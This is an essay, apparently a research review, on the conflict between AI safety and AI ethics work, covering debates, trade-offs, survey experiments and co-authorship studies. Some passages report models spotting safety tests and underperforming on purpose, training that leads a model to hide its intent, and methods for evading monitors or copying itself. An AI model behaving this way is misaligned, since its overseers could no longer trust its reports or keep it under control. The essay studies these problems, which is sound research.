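Stephen Casper, who works on interpretability (methods for understanding what happens inside a model), agreed with the warning but wanted much more emphasis on what present-day work can offer. He thought present harms matter in themselves, just as poor health and poverty do. Work on them also produces methods and laws that people could reuse. To fix social media feeds, for example, researchers would have to get better at distinguishing what people want from what they seem to want. Laws against discriminatory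 software would create auditors, legal precedents and delays that could later obstruct the release of a dangerous system.

Casper's other reason was political. He argued that people who worry about extinction had turned people who should be their allies into opponents, partly by dismissing their work. He thought this caused much more backlash than inoffensive chatbots did, but his evidence was mostly his own conversations. A commenter objected that the people building AI are the ones worth influencing, and that they regard most critics of present-day AI as "annoying scolds and culture warriors". If that is right, allying with those critics could alienate AI developers.

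Christiano agreed with Casper's main points but didn't want to overstate the overlap. He was working on ways to notice when a model produces a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason, such as knowing that someone is testing it. This problem rarely explains why a self-driving car hits a cyclist, so preventing crashes would be the wrong basis for judging or funding his research. He also expected rules against catastrophic risks to look very different from rules against discrimination.

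Casper answered that every misaligned model behaves badly on some set of inputs, and he struggled to think of a tool that would find the most dangerous of these failures but not the ordinary ones. Another participant suggested a lie detector for models, which would do little to help with a self-driving car that is unable, rather than unwilling, to drive safely.

Later work gives Casper some support. Karvonen and Marks used interpretability methods to remove most of the bias from hiring models, and safety researchers want to use similar methods to find hidden goals. This result doesn't refute Christiano, because his hardest cases involve a system that acts differently when it recognises a test, and the hiring models had no such strategy.

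### When a fix for one problem makes another worse

Jha and colleagues argue that the conflict extends beyond public relations, because progress towards one of their three ideals (reliable work, good effects on society and no AI takeover) can set back another.

In their first example, someone worried about misinformation wants chatbots to make fewer false statements, while someone worried about an AI takeover may object that a model with a more accurate picture of the world is more capable, and so more dangerous if it has the wrong goal. Likewise, a model that understands its own situation better may make fewer clumsy mistakes but also get better at recognising safety tests and deliberately underperforming on them.

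Nobody seems to have measured either effect. Jha and colleagues list both as questions for future research, including how often a method that reduces false statements also improves the abilities a model would need to deceive its developers. Any such improvement may be small compared with the abilities developers add anyway for commercial reasons. More truthful models could also be easier to oversee, since people often rely on a model's own account of what it did.

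There is better evidence that training can hide a problem instead of removing it. Developers may want to train models to keep offensive or alarming content out of their written reasoning. Jha and colleagues cite a warning from a 2025 OpenAI study that such training can cause a model "to hide its intent" while some of the bad behaviour continues. The model then looks better to users and gives its overseers less information. Similarly, Williams and colleagues' filter only replaced their booking chatbot's lies with a subtler fault.

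Reducing flattery creates a more complicated conflict. Developers could protect people from a harmful kind of manipulation by training a chatbot to contradict users who have false beliefs, such as a man convinced that he has overturned physics. But someone worried about gradual disempowerment might not want a few companies to decide when a chatbot should overrule its users. A chatbot that never contradicted anyone would avoid that danger, but it would not challenge the man's delusion.

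Some of the clearest measured conflicts are between present-day aims. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups, and a mathematical proof that it is harder to build a system that is both robust and private than one that is only robust or only private. Jha and colleagues add that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made more false statements on one test than the earlier GPT-4.5, and suggest that training for higher mathematics scores can have this side effect. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that mathematics training caused the increase.

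Other measures could serve several aims at once. Jha and colleagues mention filtering training data, which could remove both prejudiced text and text that would help a system evade control, without making the system much less useful. Another measure is evaluation by outsiders, who could look for discrimination, hidden backdoors and signs that a model works against its users.

People still have to decide what a filter or audit should look for. A filter that removes racial abuse won't remove instructions for disabling a monitor. An auditor who tests whether a model can copy itself to other computers will learn nothing about how it treats job applicants. According to Jha and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act doesn't distinguish between these kinds of audit, so officials could demand an "alignment" audit and get one that checks for the wrong fault.

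### The claim that extinction is a distraction

The better-known argument is that talk of a future AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint became common again in autumn 2026, after people who had worked at leading AI companies publicly warned that AI might kill everyone.

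In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) makes the most ambitious version of the distraction argument. He points out that the loudest warnings come from people building the systems they warn about. He argues that they put a hypothetical catastrophe at the centre of debate and so present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous investment, little regulation and concentrated authority. Governments then set up taskforces for future systems, while laws that might protect a warehouse worker from constant algorithmic surveillance remain inadequate. If he is right, the distraction is useful to the companies and won't go away when people learn more about the risks.

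Other critics have different reasons:

- The business professor Ethan Mollick thinks people should worry about the apocalypse, but he told Axios that it is "stealing all the attention" from jobs, schools and health care (*Wharton's Mollick*, Mills, 2026). He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them.
- Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that many of the people giving these warnings are sincere. He objects that their warnings can act as advertising, since a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. Talk of models that have "gone rogue" also shifts blame from the companies that failed to secure them.
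- Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), doesn't dismiss the future danger. But he thinks AI is already dangerous because it is unreliable. He cites a CNN report that a chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapons components on a Chinese ship, and that American military planes took off to help intercept it before officials discovered the mistake.

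These arguments need different evidence. Mollick's is about what the public discusses, O'Sullivan's is about who gains power and money, and Ball's is partly about who gets the blame. Marcetic's example could even persuade someone to worry about both problems, because a chatbot's mistake nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds most of them unsupported. Critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Critics also say that talk of extinction leads politicians to neglect present harms. But in 2024, California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes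 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

Both sides cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues note that it covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan replies, in effect, that its strictest duties applied to developers of very large models. Both can be true, so listing the subjects a law mentions doesn't show whether one has displaced another. Comparing which duties officials can enforce, and how much money they have to do so, would help more.

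Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as concern about extinction increased, and that foundations continued to fund organisations working on present harms. This evidence makes a collapse in support unlikely, but funding might have grown faster without the competition. They accept that concern about extinction may distract somewhat from present harms. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, so critics may not see the paper as neutral.

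### What the survey experiments found

The most direct test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

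Participants then rated different outcomes. The table shows how much the headlines about extinction changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many predictions.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
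| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If headlines about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the last three rows should contain negative numbers. Only one does, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The effect did not reappear in Study 3, the largest experiment. In that study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

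This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening article makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

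Her caution is justified because concern isn't limited in the way money and time are. A person can become more worried about extinction and remain just as worried about discrimination, but a parliamentary committee that spends eight of its ten hearings on superintelligence has only two left for everything else. The experiments also tested five headlines, not months of coverage, and the participants weren't choosing what to fund or which laws to pass. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, also distinguishes individual concern from institutional decisions. No experiment has tested O'Sullivan's claim about lobbying and power.

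Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that warnings about extinction don't hold people's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not led to sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships or poor mental health. If so, someone who wants strict rules for superintelligence might win more support by starting with present harms, much as Casper suggested.

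### How separate the researchers are

According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), critics in AI ethics accuse safety researchers of using their money and connections to take over the conversation. Safety researchers reply that working only on present harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Bristow and colleagues think these stereotypes hide many other positions and a good deal of agreement, for instance that companies need stronger regulation.

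Much of the quarrel seems to come from disagreement over one factual question, which is how likely AI is to escape human control. A researcher who thinks the chance is negligible will see almost any spending to prevent it as waste, while one who thinks it is one in ten will find the same spending far too low. They could agree on how much attention each problem gets and still disagree about whether one is a distraction from the other.

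*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured the separation between safety and ethics research through co-authorship. It used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Of the possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% could be connected in five co-authorship steps, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random.

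Roytburg and Miller also found that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But this figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels, so most of it reflects how co-authorship works in general. They also put 51% of the repeat authors in a mixed category, because their papers contained keywords from both subjects. Many researchers therefore write about both subjects, even if they seldom write with people from the other field.

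Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which safety researchers use heavily, and co-authorship doesn't reveal who reads whose work. They recommend joint conferences and tests that require a model to both resist misuse and treat groups fairly. Jha and colleagues call such plans for unification premature. A map of who works together can't show whether the two groups' aims are compatible. If the aims conflict, a single score from a joint test could hide the conflict.

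Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how papers on AI ethics and AI safety treat the other field. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, this time including preprints. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 mentioned both sets of concerns without really connecting them, 59 tried to build on both, and 32 attacked the other side. About 1.5% of ethics papers were in this last group, roughly four times the share of safety papers.

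The researchers checked 272 of the scores themselves. They reached substantial agreement with the model, but only after reading its reasons and changing some of their own judgements, so the check wasn't fully independent. Most scientific papers are about a narrow question, and someone who studies errors in face recognition has little reason to discuss superintelligence, so the 95.4% is not evidence of hostility. Open conflict is rare in the research, though it gets a lot of publicity.

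Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't think the two communities need to merge, and they warn that a forced merger could suppress useful disagreement. They propose five problems on which both could work:

- what a test of an AI system can prove, since both fields complain that tests often fail to measure what their designers intended
- how safeguards interfere with one another, and who suffers when they do
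- who should have access to open models, which anyone can download, given that openness spreads power but also helps criminals
- how groups of AI systems can fail together even when each seems safe alone
- how the public can oversee companies that are racing one another

Only six of the 163 papers dealt with groups of AI systems, although OpenAI's agents have since shown at Hugging Face how such a group can go wrong. The research on conflicting safeguards has a similar gap. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with making models robust, for example against deliberate attacks, but none of the 59 papers that built on both fields did. Researchers who know how to make models robust still mostly work apart from those who know whom this might harm, so the trade-offs that Jha and colleagues describe may stay unmeasured.
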